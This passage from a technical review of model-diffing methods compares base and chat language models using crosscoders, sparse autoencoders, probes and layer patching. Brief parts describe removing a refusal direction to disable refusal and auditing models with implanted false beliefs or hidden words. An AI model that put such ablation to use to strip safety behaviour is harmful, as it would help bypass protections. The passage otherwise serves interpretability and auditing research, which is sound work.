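Zhou first had instruction-tuned models from four families write one reply per prompt, using their chat templates. Zhou then ran each reply through the base model with a raw prompt, the tuned model with its template, and the tuned model with a raw prompt, and repeated the test with replies written by the base models. The table shows the results already mentioned alongside the effect of the template itself, with bootstrap intervals in brackets. All values are differences in late-layer KL divergence, in nats, and the "matched" rows use Zhou's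 endpoint matching.

| Text and analysis | Tuned with template − base raw | Tuned raw − base raw | Tuned with template − tuned raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's text | 1.181 (1.153 to 1.211) | 0.549 (0.531 to 0.568) | 0.632 (0.611 to 0.654) |
| Tuned model's text, matched | 0.548 (0.502 to 0.594) | 0.202 (0.158 to 0.247) | 0.357 (0.306 to 0.411) |
| Base model's text | 0.610 (0.135 to 1.079) | 0.429 (0.155 to 0.639) | 0.181 (−0.105 to 0.467) |
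| Base model's text, matched | 0.025 (−0.183 to 0.233) | 0.012 (−0.040 to 0.064) | −0.106 (−0.274 to 0.111) |

On the tuned model's text, the total of 1.181 splits into 0.549 without the template and 0.632 from adding it. More than half of the difference therefore comes from changing the prompt while the weights stay fixed. (The matched rows don't add up exactly, because each comparison matches its own set of tokens.)

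Zhou's design doesn't include the base model with the template. The 0.632 could therefore reflect a response learned in post-training, or an effect that the extra tokens would also have on the base model. Testing this condition would take little compute, since replay doesn't require the base model to generate any text.

After matching, no clear delay or effect of the template itself remains on the base model's text. The template's effect on the tuned model's text is still 0.357 nats after matching.

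The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that instruction-tuned models settle later when they process the kind of reply they write themselves. This delay is larger with their template. A modest delay on base-model text remains possible, because the interval with the template extends to 0.233 nats.

### Who wrote the continuation

Replaying one model's reply through another gives both models the same text, but doesn't make that text equally natural for both. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures the average displacement between a model's activations on reference answers and on its own answers to the same questions. If an analyst replays a tuned model's reply through its base model, some of the difference between the two models' activations may be this kind of displacement.

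Post-trained models can also detect that someone else wrote part of their reply. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B could report when researchers had written the start of its answer. The model stopped reporting this when the researchers replaced its stored attention data for the user's message with data from a prompt that suited the inserted text.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models accepted an inserted reply about bread as intentional when researchers added a vector for "bread" to the activations before the reply. Earlier activations therefore seem to affect how a model treats inserted text. A difference between models that appears only on replayed text may come from a mismatch between that text and a model's earlier activations, rather than from the content under study.

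Running both models' text through both checkpoints helps separate the effect of training from the effect of reading another model's text. Suppose training changes a measure by w, and reading the other model's text changes it by f in both checkpoints. The tuned model's score minus the base model's is then w − f on the tuned model's text and w + f on the base model's text, so the average is w. For Zhou's unmatched results without the template, this average is 0.489 nats. It is doubtful that f is the same for both models, so running human-written text through them as well would be a useful check.

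Maczan's comparison of activations lacks this control. Each condition's activations were averaged over the replies generated in that condition, so the distances between the averages partly reflect different words. The tuned model without its template lay, on average, 38 percent of the way along a line from the base model's average activation to that of the tuned model with its template. This figure also ignores any movement away from the line.

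### System prompts and start-of-sequence tokens

A chat template can add instructions as well as markers. The Qwen template in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* includes a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Removing this template therefore removes both the markers and the instruction. To separate their effects, an analyst can run the template without the instruction, and the raw prompt with the instruction in plain words.

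Yao and colleagues supplied no system message, which is a sensible default, but some chat templates insert one anyway. Qwen2.5's template adds a message describing the model as a helpful assistant, and Llama 3.1's adds one containing dates. The analyst should therefore check the final prompt as well as the settings.

Start-of-sequence tokens are easy to get wrong because software often adds them automatically. A Llama chat template already includes one, so passing the formatted prompt through the tokenizer can add a second. If the raw prompt has none, its first word may have the very large activation that many models produce at the first position.

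Even with one start token in each prompt, averaging over the whole prompt can create a difference due to prompt length. Suppose the first activation has length 100 and the others have length 1, roughly as in Llama 3 8B. The first token then contributes a vector of length 100/8 = 12.5 to the average of the 8-token raw prompt, but only 100/17 ≈ 5.9 to the average of the 17-token chat prompt. Averaging only over the words of the question avoids this artifact because it leaves out the first position.

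### Is the template part of the model?

The case for treating the chat template as a confound is strongest in studies of what two checkpoints share. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether two models were related by comparing the meaning of their replies. Leaving out chat templates raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points with each of three text encoders, and they argue that raw text gives a fairer comparison with base models. The improvement is small relative to the variation between random seeds, which was about 5 points, and each test set had only about 33 pairs. Their argument is still reasonable for this purpose, because a template can make unrelated chat models sound alike.

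Removing the chat template may hide what safety training added to a model. Zhou argues that the template is part of a released model's trained interface, since developers train and deploy the model with it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that features linked to refusal in Gemma 2 were barely active during a harmful reply but became active when researchers inserted the header that starts an assistant's turn. An audit on raw text could miss this response. Templates also matter in further training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that fine-tuning instruction-tuned models without their templates strongly degraded their ability to follow instructions.

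These positions conflict only if a single comparison has to answer both questions. Comparing the raw cells shows whether training changed how the model processes ordinary text, and the tuned model's templated cell shows how it works in use. The interaction shows how much of the template's effect came from training. To study a late stage of safety training, an analyst can compare that checkpoint with the supervised fine-tuned one before it, using the same chat prompt for both because both have already learned the template.

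## Features that seem new after fine-tuning

Once two checkpoints receive the same text in the same format, an analyst can look for concepts that only the later one represents. Dictionary methods learn a list of features from the activations, and some also label each feature as old or new. These labels have often reflected how the dictionary was trained more than how the models differ.

### From sparse autoencoders to crosscoders

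A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f_j = ReLU(e_j · h + c_j)

ĥ = f_1 d_1 + … + f_D d_D + b

The encoder vector e_j and offset c_j determine how strongly feature j fires, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder vector d_j is the direction that the feature adds. Training minimizes the squared error of ĥ plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any one token. A common choice is the L1 penalty, λ Σ f_j ‖d_j‖, where λ sets its weight. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as Python code or an apology.

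Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a note they labelled preliminary, extended this to pairs of models. A crosscoder takes both models' activations for the same token and computes a single strength f_j for each feature, but gives the feature one decoder vector per model:

ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j^base + b^base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_j^chat + b^chat

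The L1 version minimizes

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct the base model, its base decoder vector should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors, for instance with the relative norm difference:

Δ_j = ½ · (1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖))

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only feature's base decoder vector can therefore be up to one fifth as long as its chat decoder vector. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) instead divides one vector's length by the sum of both lengths and uses a cut-off of 0.95,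 so the shorter vector can be at most about one nineteenth as long as the other. Counts of exclusive features from different papers may not be comparable for this reason.

### A feature at 30 percent strength

A short base decoder vector doesn't prove that the base model lacks the feature. Suppose a feature always fires at the same strength and contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.3 units to the base model's, in the same direction. Let s be the strength with which the crosscoder writes the feature into the base reconstruction, so s = f‖d^base‖. The part of the loss that depends on s is

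(0.3 − s)² + λs

This is smallest at s = 0.3 − λ/2, or at s = 0 once λ reaches 0.6. For the chat model, it is smallest at s = 1 − λ/2.

| Penalty weight λ | Strength in base reconstruction | Strength in chat reconstruction | Δ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.85 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.89 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.94 | chat-only |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | chat-only |

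The penalty subtracts the same amount from both strengths, which removes a larger share of the weaker one. In the last row, an analyst would report that fine-tuning created a feature that the base model already had at 30 percent strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The missing 0.3 units end up in the base model's reconstruction error.

### One concept split into two features

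The L1 crosscoder can also mislabel a feature that is equally strong in both models. If a concept has strength 1 in each, one shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty, before multiplying by λ, of 1 · (1 + 1) = 2. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that fire together have a total penalty of 1 · (1 + 0) + 1 · (0 + 1), which is also 2. The reconstructions are identical too, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues call the split version latent decoupling.

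The penalty is the same for a shared feature and a split pair because it adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors separately. If it used the length of the two vectors concatenated, the penalty would be √2 ≈ 1.41 for the shared feature and still 2 for the split pair. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that summing the lengths encourages exclusive features, as intended, and that the joint length doesn't produce them.

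Training can favor splitting a concept into one feature per model when the two models use it in overlapping but different sets of texts. Describing this accurately takes three features, one for texts where both models use the concept, one for texts where only the base model does, and one for texts where only the chat model does. Two features achieve the same loss and free a place in the dictionary. The supposedly chat-only feature then also fires on texts where the base model uses the concept.

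Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts. In those cases, both models seem to have the same concept but use it at different times.

### Latent scaling

To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature's chat decoder vector and measure how much of it the base model's activations contain. They look for the multiple β of the feature's contribution that best fits a set of target vectors y_i, one per token:

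minimize Σ ‖β f_i d − y_i‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σ f_i (y_i · d) / (‖d‖² Σ f_i²)

If the feature is either on or off, β is the strength of the concept in the target multiplied by how often the concept is present when the feature fires. Dividing β for the base activations by β for the chat activations gives a ratio near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for an equally shared one. In the last row of the table above, where the chat decoder vector has length 1 and f = 0.7, β is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for the base activations and 1/0.7 = 1.43 for the chat activations. The ratio is 0.30, the true relative strength.

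Two further ratios identify the cause of a false label. The error ratio uses what remains of each model's activation after subtracting every feature except the one under test. The reconstruction ratio uses each model's full reconstruction. Ignoring shrinkage in all but the first row, the ideal values are:

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk feature, 30 percent strength in base | 0.30 | 0 |
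| Decoupled feature, equal strength in both | 0 | 1 |
| Feature absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Shared feature, correctly learned | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only feature as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The 30 percent feature fails this test, but a feature at 15 percent strength would pass, so "chat-specific" is best read as "much weaker in the base model".

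### Gemma 2 2B under two penalties

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders, each with 73,728 features, on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations. One crosscoder used an L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize length. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the nk largest values of f_j(‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖) and sets the rest to zero. They tuned both to have about 100 active features per token.

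BatchTopK should reduce both artifacts. It doesn't push useful base decoder vectors towards zero, and it limits how many features can be active, so a concept split in two uses up two of those features instead of one shared feature.

| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only features | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only features | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared features | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only features with a scaling ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 | 1 |
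| Features with both diagnostic ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

About two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features were thus clearly present in the base model. The 0.6 cut-off is lenient, since even the 30 percent feature would not count as false. With the stricter cut-off of 0.2, only 13 of the 3,176 remain. BatchTopK found more features that pass the strict test, even though it labelled far fewer as chat-only, so its norm difference is conservative here.

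The BatchTopK features were also easier to interpret. One had an activation of 57 on the question "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". Another responded to requests for harmful instructions, and adding its direction to the activations made the chat model initially refuse to explain how to make cheese.

The chat model's activations are longer overall, which also distorts the histogram of Δ for both crosscoders by shifting it to the right. If they were 1.25 times as long as the base model's, a feature that fine-tuning left alone would have a Δ of 0.60, at the edge of the shared range. A feature that was a quarter as strong in the base model as in the chat model before this lengthening would move from 0.88 to 0.90 and become chat-only. The scaling ratios would also all fall by a fifth. Rescaling both models' activations to the same typical length before training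 the crosscoders would correct this, provided that the huge first-token activations don't determine the typical length.

The number of chat-only features also depends on the dictionary and its training text. A smaller crosscoder that other researchers trained on the same layer had 265 chat-only features out of 16,384, a much lower share than the 3,176 out of 73,728. Minder and colleagues suggest this is partly because those researchers didn't use Gemma's chat template.

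### Testing the features on behavior

Minder and colleagues ran a causal experiment to test whether the features labelled chat-only help explain how the models behave. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat contributions f_j d_j^chat of a chosen set of features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence of the resulting predictions from the chat model's normal predictions on 512 conversations.

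Among the 3,176 features with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the top half removed 50 percent of the divergence near the start of the reply (tokens 2 to 10), while adding the bottom half removed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by Δ didn't separate important features from unimportant ones. Ranking by latent scaling did, and adding the top half of that ranking came close to the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful features, but labels based on its norms were misleading.

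Model-specific features fire more often than shared ones, which may confound the experiment. A set of features that fires more often adds more to the activations and might reduce the divergence partly for that reason. Comparing sets with the same total contribution would rule this out.

Both crosscoders also missed a great deal. Swapping in the chat reconstruction, with all features included, reduced the divergence over full replies by 59 percent, and swapping in only the chat model's reconstruction error reduced it slightly more. An analyst who reads only the feature list therefore ignores the reconstruction error, which matters at least as much as the features over a full reply.

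Chat templates complicate the result further. About 40 percent of the BatchTopK chat-only features fired mainly on template tokens. Using the chat model's activations only at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else worked about as well as adding the best half of the features. Some of these features may reflect the chat model's ability to process the template, which the base model never learned, rather than a new concept such as refusal. In the Llama models, Minder and colleagues replaced several template markers with ordinary strings such as "####" because the markers' embeddings were so different.

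### When BatchTopK finds too little

The same experiment on four other pairs of models gave similar results. Between 49 and 98 percent of the L1 crosscoders' chat-only features were false, compared with at most 13 percent for BatchTopK. For a Gemma model fine-tuned on medical text and a Qwen model trained further on reasoning, the BatchTopK rate was zero only because BatchTopK labelled no features as fine-tuning-only. An auditor might take this to mean that the training added nothing.

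BatchTopK favours shared features because it selects features by their total contribution to both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it ranks a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model above an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Choosing the top features separately for each model removed this bias and produced more chat-only features, but the additional ones showed decoupling.

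Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found a related effect with the L1 penalty. Exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated topics. In their simulations, this happened when the dictionary had roughly as many features as there were true concepts, but not when it had many more. With a dictionary that small, an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be worth learning. Designating about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared, and penalizing those much less, made the exclusive ones easier to interpret.

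In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) address fine-tuning on narrow topics, which changes activations only slightly and rarely. They reserve 80 percent of the dictionary for features that the two models needn't share, and train these features to predict the difference between the models' activations. On 10 models with known changes, such as false beliefs or a hidden word, the top features by decoder norm included ones that controlled the trained behavior. Their default training text includes the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have, but they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

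Jiralerspong and Bricken, whose crosscoders also work across tokenizers, went further and fixed in advance which features belong to which model. In simulations, this recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts labelled as exclusive. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a false one. That seems right if someone checks the features. For each feature assigned to one model, the design sets the other model's decoder vector to zero, so a zero is no longer evidence that the other model lacks the concept.

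They check whether a feature is exclusive to one model by carrying its direction into the other model with a separately fitted linear map, adding it to the activations, and seeing whether the two models' replies change in similar ways. A large difference is evidence that the feature is exclusive, but a poor map could also produce one. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) avoids decoder norms by training features only on the change in what the MLP blocks compute, so every feature reflects fine-tuning by construction. Comparing two reruns of the same fine-tuning would presumably also yield such features, so their existence alone doesn't show that a change is important.

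Some crosscoder designs can hide features that are exclusive to one model. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested a crosscoder whose features are small blocks of several dimensions. The crosscoder often put a concept found only in model A and another found only in model B into the same block. The block then has substantial decoder vectors in both models, so it looks shared even though the models share neither concept.

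### Old features that fire in new places

A crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that now fires on different texts, which Minder and colleagues list as a limitation of the method. An SAE trained only on the base model is better suited to finding such old concepts, because its features existed before fine-tuning.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) trained such SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them to the chat versions. The share of variance left unexplained rose by about 5 percentage points when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by another 2 to 3 points when the activations came from the chat model. Most of this increase came from the change in text, but it would have looked like an effect of fine-tuning if the text and the model had changed at once.

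A low average reconstruction error only partly supports the conclusion that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire, which is called feature drift. If a new feature accounts for a thousandth of the variance, an SAE trained on the base model can miss it completely with little change in average error. That SAE also represents everything in terms of base-model features, so a new concept can show up as an odd combination of old ones.

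To test for drift, Galichin and colleagues selected tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine below 0.9 and compared which features were active. The overlap, defined as the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per model, the two models shared about 18 to 67. The comparison lacks a baseline for how much the overlap falls when activations move by the same amount in a random direction. Small movements can replace features that only just made the top 100, which may account for some of the apparent drift.

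Their case study of refusal is more convincing, because it includes interventions. They computed a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B's chat version as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Then they approximated it with the 64 base-SAE features that responded most to harm:

| Source of the 64 features | Cosine with refusal direction | Share of safe replies after removing the approximation |
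|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 0.1 |
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | about 0.7 |

Removing the first approximation disabled refusal about as well as removing the true direction did, so features from the base dictionary can capture a mechanism that controls refusal. Still, a cosine of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained, and some of that could be new. Only 5 of the 64 features appeared in both lists, but part of this low overlap could come from the prompt format, because the chat activations were taken at the end of a chat template and the base activations at a line break after a plain instruction.

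*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports a less successful attempt, in which a base SAE for Gemma 2 2B gave "chat-specific" features that nobody could interpret. Possible reasons included the template tokens, too small a dictionary, and chat text in the SAE's training data. The features that seem to drift may therefore depend considerably on the SAE.

### Dictionaries trained on the difference

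Another option is to train an SAE directly on h_chat − h_base, which leaves no capacity for concepts that stayed the same. In the causal test on Gemma 2 2B, this "diff-SAE" did much better than a crosscoder, according to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*:

| Method | Divergence removed by reconstruction | Divergence removed by error |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | about 60% | about 60% |
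| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

A diff-SAE with only 2,304 features still removed 82 percent, so its advantage doesn't depend on a large dictionary. But a diff-SAE can also make unchanged features look new. If fine-tuning only made every activation 10 percent longer, the difference would be 0.1 · h_base. The diff-SAE would learn the base model's ordinary concepts, and all of them would look like changes. Rescaling the activations before subtracting them prevents this.

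It's also impossible to tell from the difference alone which model changed its use of a concept. If the base model represents uncertainty on some text and the chat model doesn't, the difference points away from uncertainty, and the SAE may learn this as a feature for confidence. Measuring the feature's direction separately in each model's activations, as latent scaling does, would show that the chat model had stopped representing uncertainty on that text.

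### Dictionaries that differ by seed

Some analysts train a separate SAE for each model and look for features without a match. This method can turn up many unmatched features even if the models are identical. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs with a TopK rule depended more on the seed than those with an L1 penalty. If crosscoders behave the same way, BatchTopK may reduce false chat-only labels while making the list of features less repeatable.

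In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted two features as a match if their decoder vectors had a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in another SAE about 75 percent of the time. At that rate, about 4,000 of an SAE's 16,384 features would seem new in a comparison of GPT-2 with itself.

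The features that almost never reappeared mattered less than the stable ones. Silencing four times as many of them still did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions. They often responded to fragments of words. But together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every SAE, so different seeds seem to divide one region along different axes. An unmatched feature in the chat model's dictionary might therefore come from a different division of a region that the base dictionary already covers. Checking how much of the feature's decoder vector lies in that region of the base dictionary would help, but the region is large, so the analyst also needs the value for an unrelated direction as a baseline.

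One control is to train two dictionaries on the base model with different seeds and count the unmatched features. A comparison of the base and fine-tuned models suggests a change only if it leaves more features unmatched than this. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) avoids the matching problem by starting from the base model's dictionary and fine-tuning it for the changed model, so each feature corresponds to one in the original dictionary. Continued training could move the features even if the model had not changed. Training the base model's dictionary for just as long on more base-model activations would show how far they move from this alone.

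### Moving a probe or training a new one

Linear probes pose the same choice between keeping an old instrument and fitting a new one. Suppose a probe for harmful requests reads one coordinate and flags any prompt that scores above 1. In the base model, safe prompts average 0 on this coordinate and harmful ones average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Four invented outcomes of fine-tuning look like this:

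| Effect of fine-tuning | AUC, old probe | Safe prompts flagged by old probe | AUC, retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2% | 1.00 |
| Every activation shifts by 1.5 along the coordinate | 1.00 | 84% | 1.00 |
| The difference between classes moves to another coordinate | 0.50 | 2% | 1.00 |
| The difference between classes disappears | 0.50 | 2% | 0.50 |

The old probe's AUC doesn't show whether information was moved or lost. Retraining the probe shows whether the information is still present, but not whether it moved. Neither AUC changes under the constant shift, which would make a deployed monitor raise false alarms on most safe prompts. The nearly unchanged AUCs that Tsatsos found for transferred probes could therefore occur alongside a shift that makes the old threshold unusable. Reporting false alarms at that threshold alongside both AUCs would reveal the shift.

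Retraining the probe introduces its own artifacts. A linear probe trained on 500 prompts in 4,096 dimensions can usually fit any labels perfectly, so only its accuracy on new prompts is informative. The probe can also learn a property that merely accompanies harm, such as a word common in harmful prompts, and so hide the loss of the original representation.

Comparing the directions of the old and new probes can also mislead, because each direction is estimated from a limited sample. Suppose a probe's direction is the difference between two class averages, each taken over 100 prompts, and the prompts vary equally along 1,000 directions. If the true averages are 10 standard deviations apart, the squared length of the true difference is 100, and sampling noise adds about 20. Two estimates from separate sets of prompts would then be about 34 degrees apart (a cosine of about 100/120), even if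 the model has not changed. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints reduces this error. Fitting the probe twice on the base model, with different prompts each time, shows how large the error is.

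## Swapping layers between models as a check

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. In Dalton's addition experiments, probes recovered the carried digit about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and at the end of post-training. Dalton then took 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries and copied activations from one problem into the other, just before the model calculated a column. This should have changed only one digit of the answer, but never did. A method that learns which part of the activation to copy worked in 1.6 percent of cases for the fine-tuned checkpoint and 12.5 percent for the final one. Dalton may have tested the wrong place, so the model could still use the carry information, but the probes' accuracy is no evidence that it does.

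A difference between two models' readouts may have no effect on what the models do. If the models share an architecture and one was made by further training the other, an analyst can test for an effect by copying part of one model into the other and checking whether the behavior carries over.

### Exchanging MLP blocks

Zhou used such exchanges to study the convergence gap, the distance between a layer's decoded prediction and the model's own final one. A graft put the instruction-tuned model's MLP blocks into the base model, and a swap put the base model's blocks into the tuned one. Each exchange covered about 40 percent of the layers, and the preceding text stayed the same. The table gives the average change in the gap over the last fifth of the layers, in nats, for five model families:

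| Exchange | Early blocks | Middle blocks | Late blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned blocks in base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base blocks in tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Late blocks had the largest average effect in both directions. Their effect had the same sign in every family, but the late graft added 0.61 nats in Gemma 3 4B and only 0.12 in Mistral 7B.

Any large change near the output might widen the gap, so Zhou also tried random changes matched to the real one. These widened the gap by 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real graft in the same experiment, so size alone doesn't explain the effect. But most random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions barely affect the likely next tokens, so a stricter control would be to graft late blocks from a model fine-tuned on something unrelated, such as code.

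A later audit with 600 prompts weakened the graft result. The late graft added only 0.070 nats (interval −0.048 to 0.189), while the late swap still removed 0.625 nats (0.201 to 1.076). Swapping a window just before the late one also removed 0.384 nats. Zhou concludes that the late blocks were the most influential of those tested, but does not claim a sharp boundary or a self-contained module.

The endpoint can mislead here too, because swapping layers also changes the final prediction. If the tuned late blocks sharpen that prediction, grafting them in will tend to increase the gap and removing them will tend to reduce it, even at layers the swap didn't touch. The random control doesn't address this, since random changes don't tend to sharpen predictions. Measuring the original and the hybrid against the same fixed endpoint would address it.

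The hybrids' writing can be compared without relying on this metric. Zhou did this with Gemma, chosen for its large effects. In blind comparisons on prompts that test assistant style, the unmodified tuned model beat the version with base late blocks 94.7 percent of the time. Swapping the early blocks barely changed the style score. The late blocks clearly affect how this model writes, but these results don't show that this is because its predictions settle later.

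### Four combinations of early and late layers

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou asks whether the effect of a descendant model's late layers depends on what its earlier layers did. The method, cross-patching, cuts the base model and its descendant at the same depth. U is the residual stream at the cut, for every token position, and L is the set of layers after the cut. The subscripts B and D stand for the base model and the descendant.

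The score is the two-token difference mentioned earlier, taken where the models first disagree after the same raw prompt. With t⁺ for the descendant's choice and t⁻ for the base model's, the score for any combination of state and late layers is

Y(U, L) = logit of t⁺ − logit of t⁻

where a logit is a token's score before the softmax. Replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's has one effect on the base model's state and another on the descendant's:

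Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

The interaction is their difference:

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

If C is zero, the new late layers have the same effect on either state. If C is positive, their effect is larger on the state from the descendant's own early layers.

Suppose a base model begins its reply to a harmful request with "First" and its descendant begins with "Sorry". These invented scores give the lead of "Sorry" over "First":

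| State at the cut | Base late layers | Descendant's late layers | Effect of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's | −1.0 | −0.2 | Δ_B = 0.8 |
| Descendant's | 0.3 | 2.7 | Δ_D = 2.4 |

Here C is 1.6. The descendant's late layers add only 0.8 to the base model's state, and the hybrid is still more likely to output "First". An analyst who swapped late layers only within the descendant would instead measure an effect of 2.4 and might wrongly conclude that the late layers contain the refusal.

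The extra combinations are also needed when studying a single model. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that changing one component at a time generally can't reveal whether its effect would persist if another part of the model also changed.

C measures how much the early and late halves depend on each other, although Zhou calls it "upstream dependence". The formula is symmetric. Replacing the early state adds 1.3 under the base model's late layers and 2.9 under the descendant's, so the difference is again 1.6.

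The MLP exchanges can be read the same way, with U now standing for everything outside the exchanged blocks. The graft gives Δ_B, and the swap with its sign reversed gives Δ_D. The interaction is about 0.17 nats in the original averages (0.51 − 0.34) and about 0.56 in the audit (0.625 − 0.070). The weak graft in the audit may therefore mean that the tuned late blocks depend on the rest of the tuned model, though the endpoint problem affects these figures too.

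### Large late effects with and without an interaction

The late layers of OpenMath2, a descendant of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, work almost equally well on the base model's state and on OpenMath2's own. On mathematical prompts, they raised the lead of OpenMath2's preferred token by 3.43 logits from the base model's state and by 3.28 from OpenMath2's. The difference between the two, the interaction, was −0.15 logits, with an interval that included zero.

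Instruction-tuned models behaved differently. Averaged over five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers added 0.76 logits on the base state and 2.44 on the tuned state. The mean difference, or interaction, was 1.68 logits (1.60 to 1.76), and it was positive in every pair. Swapping in the tuned late layers made the tuned model's token the top prediction in 22 percent of cases on the base state and 51 percent on the tuned state. About 70 percent of the late layers' measured effect in these tuned models therefore depends on their earlier layers.

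A near-zero interaction can also mean that the two states hardly differ. If mathematical training left OpenMath2's early layers almost unchanged, U_B and U_D would be nearly the same, and C would be small whatever the late layers did. Reporting the distance between the states, or the effect of replacing the early state alone, would help rule this out.

A similar relation holds inside one model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the interaction between a component and the paths around it has an upper limit set by how far each one's output moves and how curved the remaining computation is. A large C may therefore partly reflect a large amount of training.

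Zhou also compared seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,400 mixed prompts. The interaction ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for the final version of Tulu, a model trained to follow instructions. The prompts were the same, but the descendants first disagree with the base model at different positions and over different tokens, so some of this range could come from differences in the kind of token.

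### Training on identical answers

Released models differ in many ways, so Zhou also trained pairs of descendants on the same source problems and answers, for the same number of updates. The models had to give each answer plainly, in JSON, in XML or spelled backwards. One descendant in each pair was asked for the format in ordinary English, and the other was given a made-up code such as "::DAX::". Every model followed the requested format at least 99.8 percent of the time.

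| Base model and run | C, ordinary English | C, made-up code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, first | 0.83 | 3.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, second | 0.37 | 9.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, third | 1.58 | 5.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first | −4.55 | −2.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second | −6.22 | −2.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third | −3.82 | 2.91 |

The code raised C in all six runs, by an average of 5.56 logits for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama. Models can therefore learn the same answers with their early and late layers contributing differently. This is plausibly because the base model's early layers can already interpret a request for JSON but cannot interpret the code.

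Zhou describes the change as a shift towards greater dependence on the descendant's own early layers. That fits Qwen, but the Llama results are harder to interpret. Five of the six Llama values are negative, which means the new late layers had more effect on the base model's state than on the descendant's. Perhaps the descendant's early layers had already favored the right answer, leaving the late layers less to add. In all three Llama runs, C was also closer to zero with the code, so the choice of state made less difference.

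### Finding the early layers behind a difference

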